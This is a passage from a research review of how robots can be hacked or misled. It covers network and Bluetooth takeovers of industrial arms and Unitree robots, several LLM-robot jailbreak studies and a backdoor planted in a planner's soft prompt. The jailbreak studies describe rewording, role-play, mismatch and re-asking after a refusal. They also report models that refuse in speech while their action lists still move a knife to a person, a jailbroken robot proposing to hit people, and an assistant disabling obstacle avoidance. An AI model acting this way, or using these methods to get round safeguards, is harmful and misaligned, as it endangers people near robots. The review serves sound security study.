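IOActive found a login problem in this service in 2017, and the thesis lists a 2020 entry for a flaw in it that let people control core functions of the robot without identifying themselves. The 2026 flaw is at least as damaging to the robot's computer. Mens says that control of an arm "may pose hazards to humans" and that an intruder could spread to a whole fleet. Neither the company nor Mens says whether the intruder could also alter the force and speed limits, so it is unclear whether the worst part of the 2017 attack is possible on a current arm.

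MiR has not fixed the weakness in its mobile robots as completely as Zhu and colleagues suggest. In *PSA-007* (2021), MiR says that robots shipped since June 2020 have unique passwords for the safety controller, and it asks owners of older robots to change theirs. The advisory, last revised in September 2025, still lists all MiR robots as affected. A robot delivered in 2019 whose owner missed the notice may therefore be as easy to reprogram as the one Taurer's team attacked. CISA's *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software* describes the MiR flaws as a group as easy to exploit, with attack programs publicly available for some of them. It lists manufacturing, healthcare and transport among the sectors that use the robots.

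More recent findings on MiR robots are less alarming. Lockheed Martin's red team found two flaws in software older than version 3.0.0, and exploiting either requires a valid login. One lets an intruder run commands on the robot (MiR, *MSA-16*), and the other lets an intruder copy files from it (MiR, *MSA-13*). On its *Security Advisories* page, MiR says it is also investigating whether flaws disclosed in 2026 in PHP, a programming language for websites, affect its products.

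In the ROS exercise, the software's maintainers patched the flaw in the core package within 30 hours of receiving a proposed fix. Most of the other flaws the team had exploited were still unpatched when the paper was published.

The severity scores in these notices are poor guides to physical danger. The flaws in the Universal Robots service and MiR's safety controller both score 9.8 out of 10, although only the second is known to disable an emergency stop. The standard scoring formula covers the effect on a computer system's secrecy, integrity and availability, but not whether the computer moves a heavy machine.

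### Skill, time and money

None of the teams says how many hours an attack took or what it cost in salaries, but their accounts show what access, equipment and level of skill each attack required.

| Attack | Access | Expertise to develop it | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over the ABB arm | Network, no login | Specialist | Rig costing about $75,000 |
| Changing Universal Robots safety settings (2017) | Network, no login | Specialist | Maker's simulator |
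| Ransomware on the UR3 | At the machine, or network | Specialist | One arm |
| Reprogramming the MiR100 safety controller | Radio range | General technical skill, with knowledge of safety controllers | One robot |
| Taking over the ROS production line | Network, from a hijacked office computer | Specialist | Six simulated arms |

An attacker could spend less than the $75,000 the rig cost, because an attacker does not need a cage and can buy a second-hand arm. Quarta and colleagues found used arms on sale for $24,999 to $35,500 with the type of controller they had attacked, and for as little as $13,000 with an outdated one. An attacker may not need to buy an arm at all, because ABB offered a free simulator that shared most of its code, and therefore most of its flaws, with the real controller. Other makers, such as Kuka and Comau, gave their software only to customers, so an attacker would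 need brief access to a robot or a leaked copy.

Simulators help with the software part of an attack but cannot show exactly how a real arm will move. This matters more to someone who wants to hurt a particular person than to someone who only wants to remove a safeguard and wait for an accident.

Experts can take a robot apart in hours. Mayoral-Vilches's team dismantled the UR3 in five and a half hours, the MiR100 in four hours and twenty minutes, and the UR3e in three hours, helped by practice on the UR3. Looking for flaws took much longer. Over two years, the team found more than 100 in the three robots, and 17 of them received entries in the international register of vulnerabilities.

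Specialists did nearly all of this work. For the 2017 attack on Universal Robots, IOActive's researcher had to assemble part of the attack program by hand because the automatic tools did not work well on the arm's software. The attack on the MiR100 is the exception. It used unchanged passwords and a small alteration to a program, without needing a new programming error, and an automation technician could probably carry it out.

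Writing the UR3 ransomware also required specialists, but a person with no expertise could have plugged a prepared USB stick into the pendant. That person would need someone to supply the stick, would have to be at the machine, and would not control what the arm did next. These are serious obstacles to attacking a particular colleague.

AI tools are also lowering the skill needed to find flaws. Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells robot security products, reports that its AI tool found and demonstrated weaknesses in a UR3e through the same network service that Universal Robots had to repair in 2026. The company is advertising the tool, and the service was a promising place to look. Still, the result fits Mayoral-Vilches's stated aim of building an AI that hacks robots better than any human. It is not clear from the company's summary how much expertise the tool's operator needed.

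Much of this evidence comes from people or companies with a commercial interest in showing that robots are insecure. Mayoral-Vilches worked at Alias Robotics, which partly funded his thesis and the ROS exercise and makes the Robot Immune System, the protection product that did best in that exercise. IOActive, Trend Micro and Claroty also sell security services or products. However, ABB, MiR and Universal Robots all acknowledged the flaws described here, and not all the researchers worked for security companies. Taurer's colleague Bernhard Dieber worked at Joanneum Research, an Austrian research institute.

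The reported totals of security flaws in these robots are questionable. One chapter of the thesis counts more than 100 flaws in three robots, while another counts more than 300 in the UR3 alone. Alias Robotics' *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs* leads with a total of more than 100, but the company disclosed only 14 flaws in that release, after what it called months of failed contact with MiR. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of danger, because many only expose data or let someone copy a program.

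The tests also cover only products from ABB, Universal Robots and MiR, and Teradyne owns both Universal Robots and MiR. The red team chose Universal Robots partly because an earlier scan had found the most bugs in its ROS software, so the team's results probably overstate how vulnerable the average arm is. Quarta and colleagues caution that other makers' controllers have a similar structure but not necessarily the same flaws. The teardowns in the 2025 thesis had already appeared in 2021 in *Small Wonder*, a white paper for the Black Hat security conference.

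## Security tests of home robots, robot dogs and humanoids

A factory robot is usually on a company network, and an engineer has chosen its safety settings. Buyers of robot dogs and robotic lawnmowers set them up with a phone app, often over Bluetooth, and may leave them connected to the maker's servers. Some of these robots also take spoken orders. Strangers can try to gain access through any of these routes, sometimes without entering the building.

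Much of the research concerns Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids. Mayoral-Vilches explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. The evidence therefore covers robots that people can buy, but much less of it concerns other makers.

### Ten flaws in a robot dog

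The Unitree Go2 is a four-legged robot that people use for research, teaching, inspection and hobbies. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), based mainly at Shandong University, looked for weaknesses in the whole system around the robot's AI model. They recorded Bluetooth traffic, took the phone app apart, altered requests to Unitree's servers and probed the ports on the robot's body. They found ten flaws. Five were in the wireless set-up and network connection, four in the app, the cloud service and the AI module, and one in the hardware ports.

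| Flaw in the Go2 | Access | Bearing on movement |
|---|---|---|
| One encryption key for every robot | Radio range | A stranger can pose as the owner's app and open a control session |
| Opening message that never changes | Radio range | Same |
| Wi-Fi password readable during set-up | Radio range | Indirect: the attacker can join the robot's network |
| App that trusts any server | Network | Indirect: the attacker can read and alter the set-up of a control session |
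| Factory login password | Same network | Full control of the robot's computer |
| AI module with uneven refusals | At the machine | None shown |
| Unprotected relay in the phone app | Another app on the owner's phone | Forged movement orders |
| Weak proof of ownership | Radio range, then the internet | The attacker can register the robot as their own |
| Forced removal of the owner | Network | Indirect: the robot becomes free for the attacker to claim |
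| Open USB connection | At the machine | The attacker can replace the robot's software |

Three of these flaws give an attacker the most direct access to the motors. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network can log in with the factory password, which the owner never has to change, and then alter the programs that control movement or switch off safety software. Someone who can plug a cable into the robot can copy its software and write back an altered version that the owner could not reliably detect. Unitree's app on the owner's phone passes movement commands to the robot without checking which program sent them.

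The paper gives little evidence for the last step, from access to movement. It prints the app's code, shows the software the team extracted and lists forged requests among its tests, but it does not describe the dog moving on an attacker's command or report any test near a person. Its statement that attackers can gain "full physical control" is a reasonable inference from the access they would have.

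The AI flaw is the least convincing way to make the robot move. The Go2's voice assistant rejected inappropriate requests in English but answered equivalent requests in Chinese with insults and unsafe role-play. Huang and colleagues argue that the same gap could cause dangerous movement in robots that closely link conversation and physical control, but they observed only speech.

The paper also describes all ten flaws as previously undocumented, but at least the first two had already been documented. The security researcher Andreas Makris had published the shared key printed in the paper on X in July 2025, and he and a colleague had described the unchanging opening message in September. The paper does not report how long the work took, what it cost or whether the team told Unitree about the flaws.

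More security flaws in the Go2 have emerged since. *CVE-2026-27509*, a record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in several versions of the robot's software that lets anyone on the same network send the robot a program without logging in.

Two security researchers found what looked like a hidden remote connection preinstalled on the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). It allowed anyone to spy on customers around the world. Axios presents it as a surveillance problem, not as a way of moving the robot.

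### The same weakness in a humanoid

Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed on 20 September 2025 that a stranger within Bluetooth range could take full control of the computer in Unitree's Go2 and B2 dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots did not check the data they received during Wi-Fi setup, so an attacker could insert commands. The flaw affected all these models because their software derives from the same codebase, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could find and infect others within range without human help. Their published proof of concept only made the robot reboot.

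Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, followed this with a broader study of the G1, with two case studies, neither about movement. In the first, the robot sent data about its battery, joints and software to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. In the second, the researchers ran an AI agent on the robot's computer, and it mapped ways to attack Unitree's cloud service. They prepared logins to that service but did not use them.

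The study calls the G1's security the most mature its authors had seen in a commercial robot, even though a stranger could take over the robot by Bluetooth. Its comparison table lists the G1 as having no secrets built into its software, although the study's main finding is a key that every unit shares. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), the longer report behind the study, cites a survey that reported no known major public cyberattack on a humanoid.

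IEEE Spectrum's article, the NVD entry, the G1 study and part of the Shandong analysis all describe the same discovery, so they count as fewer than four separate findings. The Shandong team did extract the key for itself, which confirms that other people can find it.

In August 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reported another security test of the G1, which costs $20,000. Security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the robot and found two ways to take full control of its computer. One requires a connection to the robot's network and uses its AI chat service, which accepted uploaded files with almost no checks.

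The other attack starts from Bluetooth range. Unitree had encrypted each robot's key so that only its own servers could decrypt it, but the servers did so for anyone with a free account, even if they didn't own the robot. Laflamme then exploited a second weakness in the Wi-Fi set-up and a memory error in the robot's Bluetooth program. The memory error was hard to exploit reliably, so he used information from the first attack to solve that problem. He also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another, but he demonstrated this only with two robots in the same room.

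### A punch on stage in Shanghai

At GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, participants in 2025 took over an internet-connected robot by speaking to its AI assistant, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025). That robot then took control of a second, offline robot in less than three minutes. On the hackers' command, a hacked robot walked up to a mannequin on stage and punched it to the ground.

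According to the article, the attack spread by NFC, a radio link that works over a few centimetres. This may be a mistake for short-range wireless in general, since the published attacks that spread between humanoids use Bluetooth. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* briefly confirms that compromised robots at the event passed attacks to others. Both accounts are second-hand.

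*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a similar takeover that a journalist saw in person. Qu Shipei of DARKNAVY, a security company in Singapore and Shanghai, demonstrated it for the news service Yicai. About a minute after Qu began to take over a Unitree humanoid, the light on its head changed from blue to red and it stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at Yicai's reporter, swinging its fist. Qiao does not say that it made contact.

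Qu, Xu and Xiao presented their own account, *Skynet Starter Kit*, that December at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. They said that a single spoken or typed sentence to the humanoid's AI assistant gave them full control of its computer, and that they could use a flaw in Unitree's cloud service to take over any G1 connected to the internet.

A jailbreak usually leaves a robot's other safeguards in place, but this sentence made the assistant run commands on the robot's computer with the highest privileges. Anyone with those privileges can also change the safeguards that run as ordinary software there.

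heise's *39C3*, a report on the talk, adds two demonstrations. In a recording, the team drove a G1 by imitating its radio remote control, without ever having touched the robot or known its pairing password. For the second, they worked for two weeks to get past the protection around the G1's motion software. They changed the software so that the robot threw powerful punches at a test dummy when it heard a codeword.

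For the Shanghai show, the team's own account supports the voice attack, Laflamme's test supports the spread to a second robot, and the Hamburg recording supports the punch. Only the second-hand reports, which are weaker sources, describe all three happening in one sequence.

These attacks took specialists to develop. Qu has a doctorate and has found new flaws in consumer devices and in Linux. Xuangan Xiao belonged to the team that won the hacking contest at DEF CON, a large American conference, in 2021 and 2022. Xiao told Yicai that in their attack, the hacker first takes control remotely, then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. Someone with no expertise might be able to complete the first stage by repeating a sentence that an expert had written. Making the robot punch took two more weeks of expert work, although experts could also package that work for others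 to use.

### What Unitree repaired

Unitree handled the 2025 disclosure badly. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May, and it stopped answering them in July. Nine days after they published their findings, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would deliver them soon. It told the DARKNAVY team that it could fix the radio flaw only in its next generation of hardware, so G1 robots already sold will still have the flaw.

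By the summer of 2026 Unitree was more responsive. It added the missing ownership check to its servers within about two months of Laflamme's report and paid him $5,000 for reporting the two attacks. Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. The new check should block his Bluetooth attack for anyone who does not already have the robot's key. But the errors in the robot's software are harder to fix, and when The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) appeared in late August, no one had confirmed a software version that removes them.

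Another weakness affects Unitree's software updates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) warns that an attacker can obtain the key material that protects them, which could let someone alter an update that a robot would then accept as genuine. According to the entry, as of February 2026 no one had publicly documented a way to get such an update onto a robot.

Some of the openness is deliberate. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Yicai that about 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in 2024, and that the company often shipped them with remote login and low-level control switched on to make development easier. Universal Robots gave a similar reason for the openness of its factory arms. Ease of development is a weaker justification for a robot in a public place. IEEE Spectrum reported in September 2025 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing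 a Go2. Makris told the magazine that the force had ignored the researchers' attempts to contact it before they published the flaw.

Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025. Yicai found that some competitors, including Deep Robotics and EngineAI, had none as of December. Xiao said his team had gained control of a Deep Robotics robot dog in an hour, but Yicai does not explain how. Mayoral-Vilches recommends that owners who cannot wait for repairs keep their Unitree robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth.

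### How much expertise AI tools replace

Specialists did the security research on Unitree's robots, but Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker no longer needs to be one, because anyone with access to the best AI tools can now automate work that once took deep knowledge of robots. Their paper, *Cybersecurity AI*, shares its main title with the G1 study. Most of them work at Alias Robotics, which develops the AI agent they tested.

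The researchers used the agent on three consumer products: a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk, and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. Given only the product's name, the agent looked for the robot's network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, developed working attacks. The paper reports 38 flaws: 9 in the mower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner.

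Most of the serious flaws were basic. The mower gave anyone on its local network full control of its computer without a password. It also contained login details that were the same on every Hookii mower, and these gave access to the company's message server, where the agent could see 267 connected mowers. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner accepted Bluetooth connections from strangers.

The total of 38 is generous because it includes two findings about privacy law, two that the team inferred from the exoskeleton's code without building a working attack, and one that appeared only once. It also counts the lack of measures to hide the window cleaner's app code, which makes the other flaws easier to find but is hardly a flaw in itself. The team assigned the severity ratings itself.

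The paper's abstract says that finding these flaws would once have taken "months of specialized security research", but its own figures contradict this. An independent human team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and got similar results. The paper estimates that experts would need 33 hours for all three robots, less than one working week for one person. Its agent took about seven hours in total, which would make it nearly five times as fast. The paper notes that the durations are approximate and not controlled measurements.

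Speed also doesn't show that AI can replace expertise. Testing that would require giving the tool to people without security training and seeing how far they got, and this study had no such group. A human operator guided the agent throughout and stepped in for safety when tests reached the makers' cloud systems. The paper does not report how much the operator's decisions contributed, and it is inconsistent about who did what. It describes the agent as working "autonomously", but much of the exoskeleton section says that "we" scanned for the device and identified its flaws with the agent's support.

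The paper's conclusion is still fairly well supported. An agent that starts with a product name and works out an undocumented Bluetooth protocol has done a job that normally takes training. The paper also cites research in which AI systems recreated working attacks for published software flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. That research was not about robots, but it suggests that going from reading about a flaw to being able to use it is getting cheap. For products with no password, someone with general technical skill could probably now do what used to take a specialist.

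How much the newest general-purpose models add is less certain. The mower's logs date from late December 2025, before the 2026 models were released, and newer models would probably do better. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the underlying model from that of the agent's specialised tools. Laflamme, a co-author of the Alias study, also spent three months on the G1 humanoid, but Paganini's article does not say whether he used AI for that work. The three months are evidence about AI only if he used it, in which case a skilled person with such tools still needed months to defeat a robot with some real protection.

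The AI agent may also make it harder to repair flaws in time. The researchers say they reported everything to the makers before publishing. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". If AI finds flaws faster and makers do not accept reports, more robots will stay in use with known weaknesses.

### Moving a robot and injuring someone

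Taking over a robot's computer, moving its motors and hurting a person are three different achievements, and the tests support them unevenly.

| Robot | What researchers showed | What they only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Go2 robot dog | Login with the factory password; extraction of its software | Movement on a stranger's orders; disabled safety software |
| G1, by imitated radio remote | A stranger driving the robot | |
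| G1, with altered motion software | Punches at a test dummy | |
| G1, Laflamme's attack | Full control of the computer; spread to a second robot | Disabled collision detection; collisions with people |
| HOBOT window cleaner | Obedience to a stranger's motor, movement and water-spray commands | Loss of suction on a window |
| Hookii mower | Full control of one mower's computer; the ability to send orders to all 267 | Harm from a moving mower |
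| Hypershell exoskeleton | Connections from strangers | Motors pushing the wrong way |

The G1 demonstrations are the strongest evidence, because an attacker made a real humanoid move violently and, in one case, charge at a person. But nobody reports how hard the robot hit. A mannequin on a stage falls over easily and does not step aside, and the people running these demonstrations knew where the target would be. A remote attacker would have to find the victim, probably through the robot's camera, and get close before the victim moved away or the robot lost its balance.

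An attacker may only need to make a robot walk, though, rather than punch. Laflamme points out that the G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg) and could do serious damage by running into a child or stepping on someone's foot. Xu Zikai of DARKNAVY told Yicai that an out-of-control robot had injured the foot of someone at his company. The reboot that Makris published as a harmless proof might also be dangerous if it made a standing humanoid stop balancing and fall on somebody, but no one has reported testing this.

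No one has tested how well the robots' safeguards work after an intruder takes control, either. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the G1's obstacle avoidance as part of the robot's own software, so an intruder with full control of the computer could probably turn it off. A remote intruder could not reach the ABB factory arm's wired safety board, but even the emergency stop in Siemens's G1 cell relied on software on the robot's computer.

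The team sent the window cleaner 16 kinds of command without logging in, and it obeyed them, including commands to its motors. The paper says that someone within about 70 metres could switch off the suction while the robot was on a window. Without a tether, the robot would fall, so an attacker would only need to wait until someone was standing below. But the team did not switch off the suction on a window, and the 70-metre figure comes from the radio module's data sheet.

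Control of the motors would lead most directly to injury in the exoskeleton, because the machine is strapped to its wearer and the attacker does not have to aim. The evidence is also weakest for this product. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues took its app apart and found 177 commands, including some for the motors, and a programming error that might reverse a motor setting. They did not confirm the error with a working attack, and they do not report making the exoskeleton move against its wearer.

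## Experiments in getting language-driven robots to attempt harm

The specialists who made a Unitree humanoid punch a dummy first had to take control of its computer. Other researchers leave a robot's software unchanged and try to make it move harmfully by giving it ordinary instructions, which they speak, type or write on a sign. Some of these attacks take no expertise. But most of the experiments produce only a plan on a screen or a movement with nobody in the way, so they are better evidence of how the models respond to such instructions than of whether a person would be injured.

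### Asking again after a refusal

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a program that automatically writes jailbreaks for robots, and compared it with simpler methods on three systems. The first was Dolphins, an NVIDIA driving model that takes a short video and writes a plan for the car. The second was the Jackal, a small wheeled robot made by Clearpath Robotics, which the team ran with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. The third was the Unitree Go2 robot dog, whose voice assistant passed spoken requests to an OpenAI model, probably GPT-3.5.

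The team gave each system seven harmful tasks. The tasks for Dolphins all involved driving, such as going through a crosswalk full of pedestrians. The Jackal and the Go2 shared a list that included blocking an emergency exit during a fire, knocking warehouse shelves onto a person, secretly watching people, and colliding with someone nearby. They tried each task five times with each method, so each method had 35 attempts per system and 105 in total.

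| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 | Total out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 (9%) |
| Asking again as plain movements | 35 | 32 | 34 | 101 (96%) |
| Fixed jailbreak text around the request | 33 | 30 | 31 | 94 (90%) |
| PAIR, an automated method for chatbots | 9 | 5 | 17 | 31 (30%) |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 | 105 (100%) |

Direct requests nearly always failed. Five of the nine that succeeded asked Dolphins to ignore a stop sign, which it agreed to do every time. After a refusal, the researchers repeated the request in the same conversation, leaving out details that made it harmful. The Go2, for example, mostly refused to deliver a bomb on its back, but it always obeyed when asked only to do the walking and sitting that made up the delivery.

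In RoboPAIR, one language model writes a request and the robot's model answers it. Another model scores the answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and another scores whether the robot could run the code in it. The first model then uses both scores to write a new request, for up to ten rounds. PAIR, the older method for chatbots, does not check the code and has no information about the particular robot. Its requests often produced stories about harm, or calls to functions that the robot did not have. Two human experts checked the results.

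RoboPAIR succeeded 105 times and asking again succeeded 101 times, but asking again matters more for someone without expertise. It takes no program and no knowledge of how the robot works, and someone who has just been refused might do it by accident. To use RoboPAIR on the Go2, the team got the assistant to reveal its maker's hidden instructions, ran the program on a separate copy of the model, and read the resulting requests aloud to the robot through its phone app. RoboPAIR added no successes for collisions with people. Direct requests for a collision failed in all 15 attempts across the three systems, and asking again succeeded in all 15.

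The 96% needs careful reading, though, because a request that leaves out the bomb is an order any robot dog should obey, and the attacker has to supply the bomb. Robey and colleagues point out that an order to walk forward is harmful only if a person is in the way. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a robot near a cliff in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey of such attacks. A filter that checks only the words of a request can't tell whether the robot's surroundings make it harmful. In these tests, however, the model also had the refused request in its conversation. A person who had just refused to deliver a bomb would be suspicious if then told to walk over there and sit down.

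The team also found that the Go2's assistant could switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance if someone phrased the request the right way. The robot dog would then collide with any obstacle in its path. Anyone who gets past the assistant's refusals can therefore remove this second safeguard just by asking.

A jailbroken Jackal sometimes went further than the request. When the researchers asked it to look for weapons, it suggested ways to hit people with desks and chairs.

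Robey and colleagues argue that the danger is limited because attacking the Jackal or the Go2 requires physical access. That requirement is a barrier to a stranger on the internet, but not to a relative, a colleague or a visitor. A jailbreak adds little for the Go2's owner, who can already steer it from a phone. It adds more for someone who can talk to a robot but cannot steer it directly.

The team showed a draft to NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree before publishing and thanked them for their willingness to discuss it. The team does not report any repairs, how long the attacks took, or what they cost.

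### Refusing the name and accepting the act

In *BadRobot* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the robot's model and can only speak to it, as any user could. They wrote 277 harmful requests in seven categories, including physical harm, fraud and sabotage, and tried three kinds of attack on five models.

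The role-play attack tells the model to act as a bad robot. The mismatch attack exploits the fact that these planners give a spoken reply and a separate list of actions for the robot's software. It adds an instruction to always fill in the list. In one exchange, GPT-3.5's spoken reply was an apology and a refusal to attack a person with a knife, but its list of actions still moved the knife to the person. The rewording attack replaces a harmful order with an innocent-sounding description of the same movement. For example, one model refused to poison someone but agreed to a description of the movement that would do it.

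The table gives the success rates for requests to do physical harm.

| Model | Direct request | Role-play | Mismatch | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 24% | 92% | 83% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43% | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 72% | 78% | 73% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28% | 61% | 51% | 56% |
| Yi-Vision | 70% | 95% | 84% | 85% |

Direct requests succeeded much more often here than in the RoboPAIR tests, which shows how strongly success rates depend on the list of requests and on the system around the model. Comparisons within one study are more reliable than any single percentage.

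Zhang and colleagues also tried 100 existing chatbot jailbreaks of five types. These succeeded between 1% and 14% of the time, depending on the type, while direct requests succeeded 25% of the time on average. The jailbreaks clashed with the model's instructions to act as a robot, so it might accept the harmful request but reply in words instead of producing actions. Someone without expertise therefore can't count on pasting in a popular chatbot jailbreak. They would need to use one written for robots, or reword the request without a jailbreak.

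The team then connected GPT-4-turbo to two real arms, a UR3e from Universal Robots and a small myCobot from Elephant Robotics, and gave the orders by voice. They tried 35 requests for each attack, five from each category. The arms carried out 24 of the 35 on average, compared with 8 of 35 for direct requests. Only five of each 35 requests were for physical harm, so most of the successes were not attempts to hurt anyone.

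In its ethics statement, the team says a harmful attack would require an attacker with physical access and carefully worded requests, a robot without basic safety monitoring, and something like a weapon within the robot's reach. The team also describes the access as "expert-level", which is hard to reconcile with an attack that consists of talking to the robot. The weapon condition is harder to meet in an empty laboratory than in a kitchen, where a cooking robot must be able to reach the knives.

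Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, found the same gap between names and descriptions with a simpler method. They told the December 2023 versions of four chatbots that the chatbots were controlling a robot with arms and a camera, and asked them to rate tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. Of 31 harmful tasks, HuggingChat (running Meta's Llama 2) accepted 10, ChatGPT accepted 8, Google's Gemini accepted 3, and Microsoft's Copilot accepted 1.

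All four models rejected a task called "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted a task that described an instance of it, photographing a shower room at regular intervals. The models were similarly more willing to collect people's credit cards than to commit theft. The only harmful task all four accepted was taking away a disabled person's mobility aid without permission. This would be easy for a robot and could leave the person stranded, but the description contains no violent words.

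Azeem and colleagues admit that task descriptions can be ambiguous. Their blackmail task described a robot showing somebody a photograph and asking for $200, which would be an ordinary sale in an art gallery. They also ran each task only once per condition and used no robot. Their rule that a single failure makes a model unsafe is sensible for deciding whether to put it in charge of a robot, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often an attacker would succeed. One result suggests that asking a model whether a task is acceptable, as well as how difficult it is, could be an easy way to reduce errors. When the researchers asked only about difficulty, the model wrongly allowed a harmful task or blocked a harmless one in about a fifth of its answers. When they asked both questions, it did so in about an eighth.

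These results show two weaknesses that need different remedies. A model that agrees to put poison in someone's mouth has missed a harm contained in the order itself, and better training could fix that. An order to walk forward is harmless in itself, and the harm comes from the scene or from what the attacker does next. To catch that, the robot needs to keep track of earlier requests and its surroundings. An attacker could also spread the steps over several conversations, or over two robots, as Asimov's poisoner did. RoboPAIR's test was easier for the model than that, because it kept the refused request and the new one together.

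Zhang and colleagues tested a check on LLaVA-1.5 that compares what the robot says with what it is about to do. It cut the success rate of the mismatch attack from 36% to 21%, but that of the rewording attack only from 60% to 58%. This would be expected, because the model's words and actions agree after a rewording. Training the model on experience from a simulated world cut the rewording attack's success rate to 49% but raised the role-play attack's from 40% to 46%.

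### What newer models refuse

The models in these experiments are old. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, May 2026) tested five newer ones. It used 590 images of scenes that a robot or a self-driving car might face, 500 from existing collections and 90 made for the study by an image generator. Each image came with a harmful instruction and a harmless one that the machine could carry out in that scene, and the model had to answer "okay" or "deny". In one picture, the harmful instruction was to smash a water bottle against the counter and the harmless one was to put it in a drawer.

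| Model | Harmful instructions refused | Harmless instructions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 88.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.3% | 94.9% |

Models now normally refuse plainly worded harmful requests, without losing much usefulness. Google's model for robots refused the fewest harmful instructions of the five models tested. The other four are small, fast versions of general models, and Google has since released a successor to its robot model, so the best current refusal rates may be higher.

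Yeke and colleagues then attacked Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 with RoboPAIR and the three BadRobot methods. They tested each attack on the model with no defence, with a Google safety prompt that adds written instructions to the model's input, and with RoboGuard, which translates the request into robot actions and tests them against rules. The attack success rates, pooled over all 590 images, were as follows.

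| Attack | No defence | Google's safety prompt | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 75% | 72% | 75% |
| RoboPAIR | 56% | 53% | 36% |
| Role-play | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| Mismatch | 9% | 2% | 9% |

The most obvious tricks have lost most of their effect. The mismatch attack did slightly worse than a plain harmful request, which the model accepted about 12% of the time. Rewording was the strongest attack, with a 74% success rate across all settings, and neither defence made much difference to it. On three of the six image sets, the model with Google's prompt accepted every reworded request. RoboGuard also struggles with rewording because its translation into robot actions sometimes drops the words that make a request dangerous, such as "boiling" or "violently".

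The 74% probably overstates how easy it is to get the model to do harm. In BadRobot's method, a language model rewrites each harmful instruction to sound innocent, and the benchmark's scoring program counts an "okay" as a success. If the rewriting removes the harm along with the harmful words, the model is right to accept the instruction. The results also vary between image sets, from 29% to 99% for the same attack on the same undefended model. Some of that variation may come from how well the rewriting preserved the harm in each set.

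Even so, the benchmark supports the earlier finding about non-experts. The attack that still worked despite both newer training and added defences resembles ordinary speech. A person with no technical skill can leave out an incriminating word, although they would have to think of wording that still makes the robot do the damage.

Yeke and colleagues used only English, one still image per request and no physical robots. A real robot monitors a scene continuously, and its model might detect halfway through a task that something is wrong, but an attacker could also watch the robot and adapt.

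### A trigger planted by a supplier

Unlike a jailbreak, a backdoor doesn't require anyone to get around the model's safeguards once the robot is in use. In *MuTRAP*, a Binghamton University study accepted for the 2026 robotics conference IROS, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a household robot's planner.

Many robots share a large language model on a central server. A supplier can adapt it to a particular job, leaving the model itself unchanged, by training a soft prompt, a small set of extra numbers that the robot sends with each request. The Binghamton team hid the backdoor in the soft prompt, so inspecting the large model would not reveal it. An attacker would have to supply the soft prompt's training data or have access to where the training happens.

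The team trained the planner to produce the normal plan for a normal request and the attacker's plan for a request that also contains a trigger word. To find triggers, the team first used an optimisation procedure to search the model's vocabulary for the short letter combinations most likely to bring out the harmful plan. It then added triggers chosen from the results to a tenth of the training examples.

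This search makes the backdoor harder to notice. When the team planted ten triggers chosen by hand, random words that were not triggers also produced the harmful plan up to 72% of the time, so an owner would soon notice the problem. With ten triggers from the search, this happened at most 2.5% of the time, and every trigger worked at least 97.5% of the time.

The researchers tested the method on seven models with two triggers each. A trigger produced every step of the harmful plan in 97% to 100% of cases. Without a trigger, the planners behaved safely more than 99% of the time. In a household simulator, five of the planners did ordinary chores about as well as versions without the backdoor. Llama 2's average success rate was 70.7% with the backdoor and 68.8% without it. A buyer who tested the robot on normal work would therefore have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

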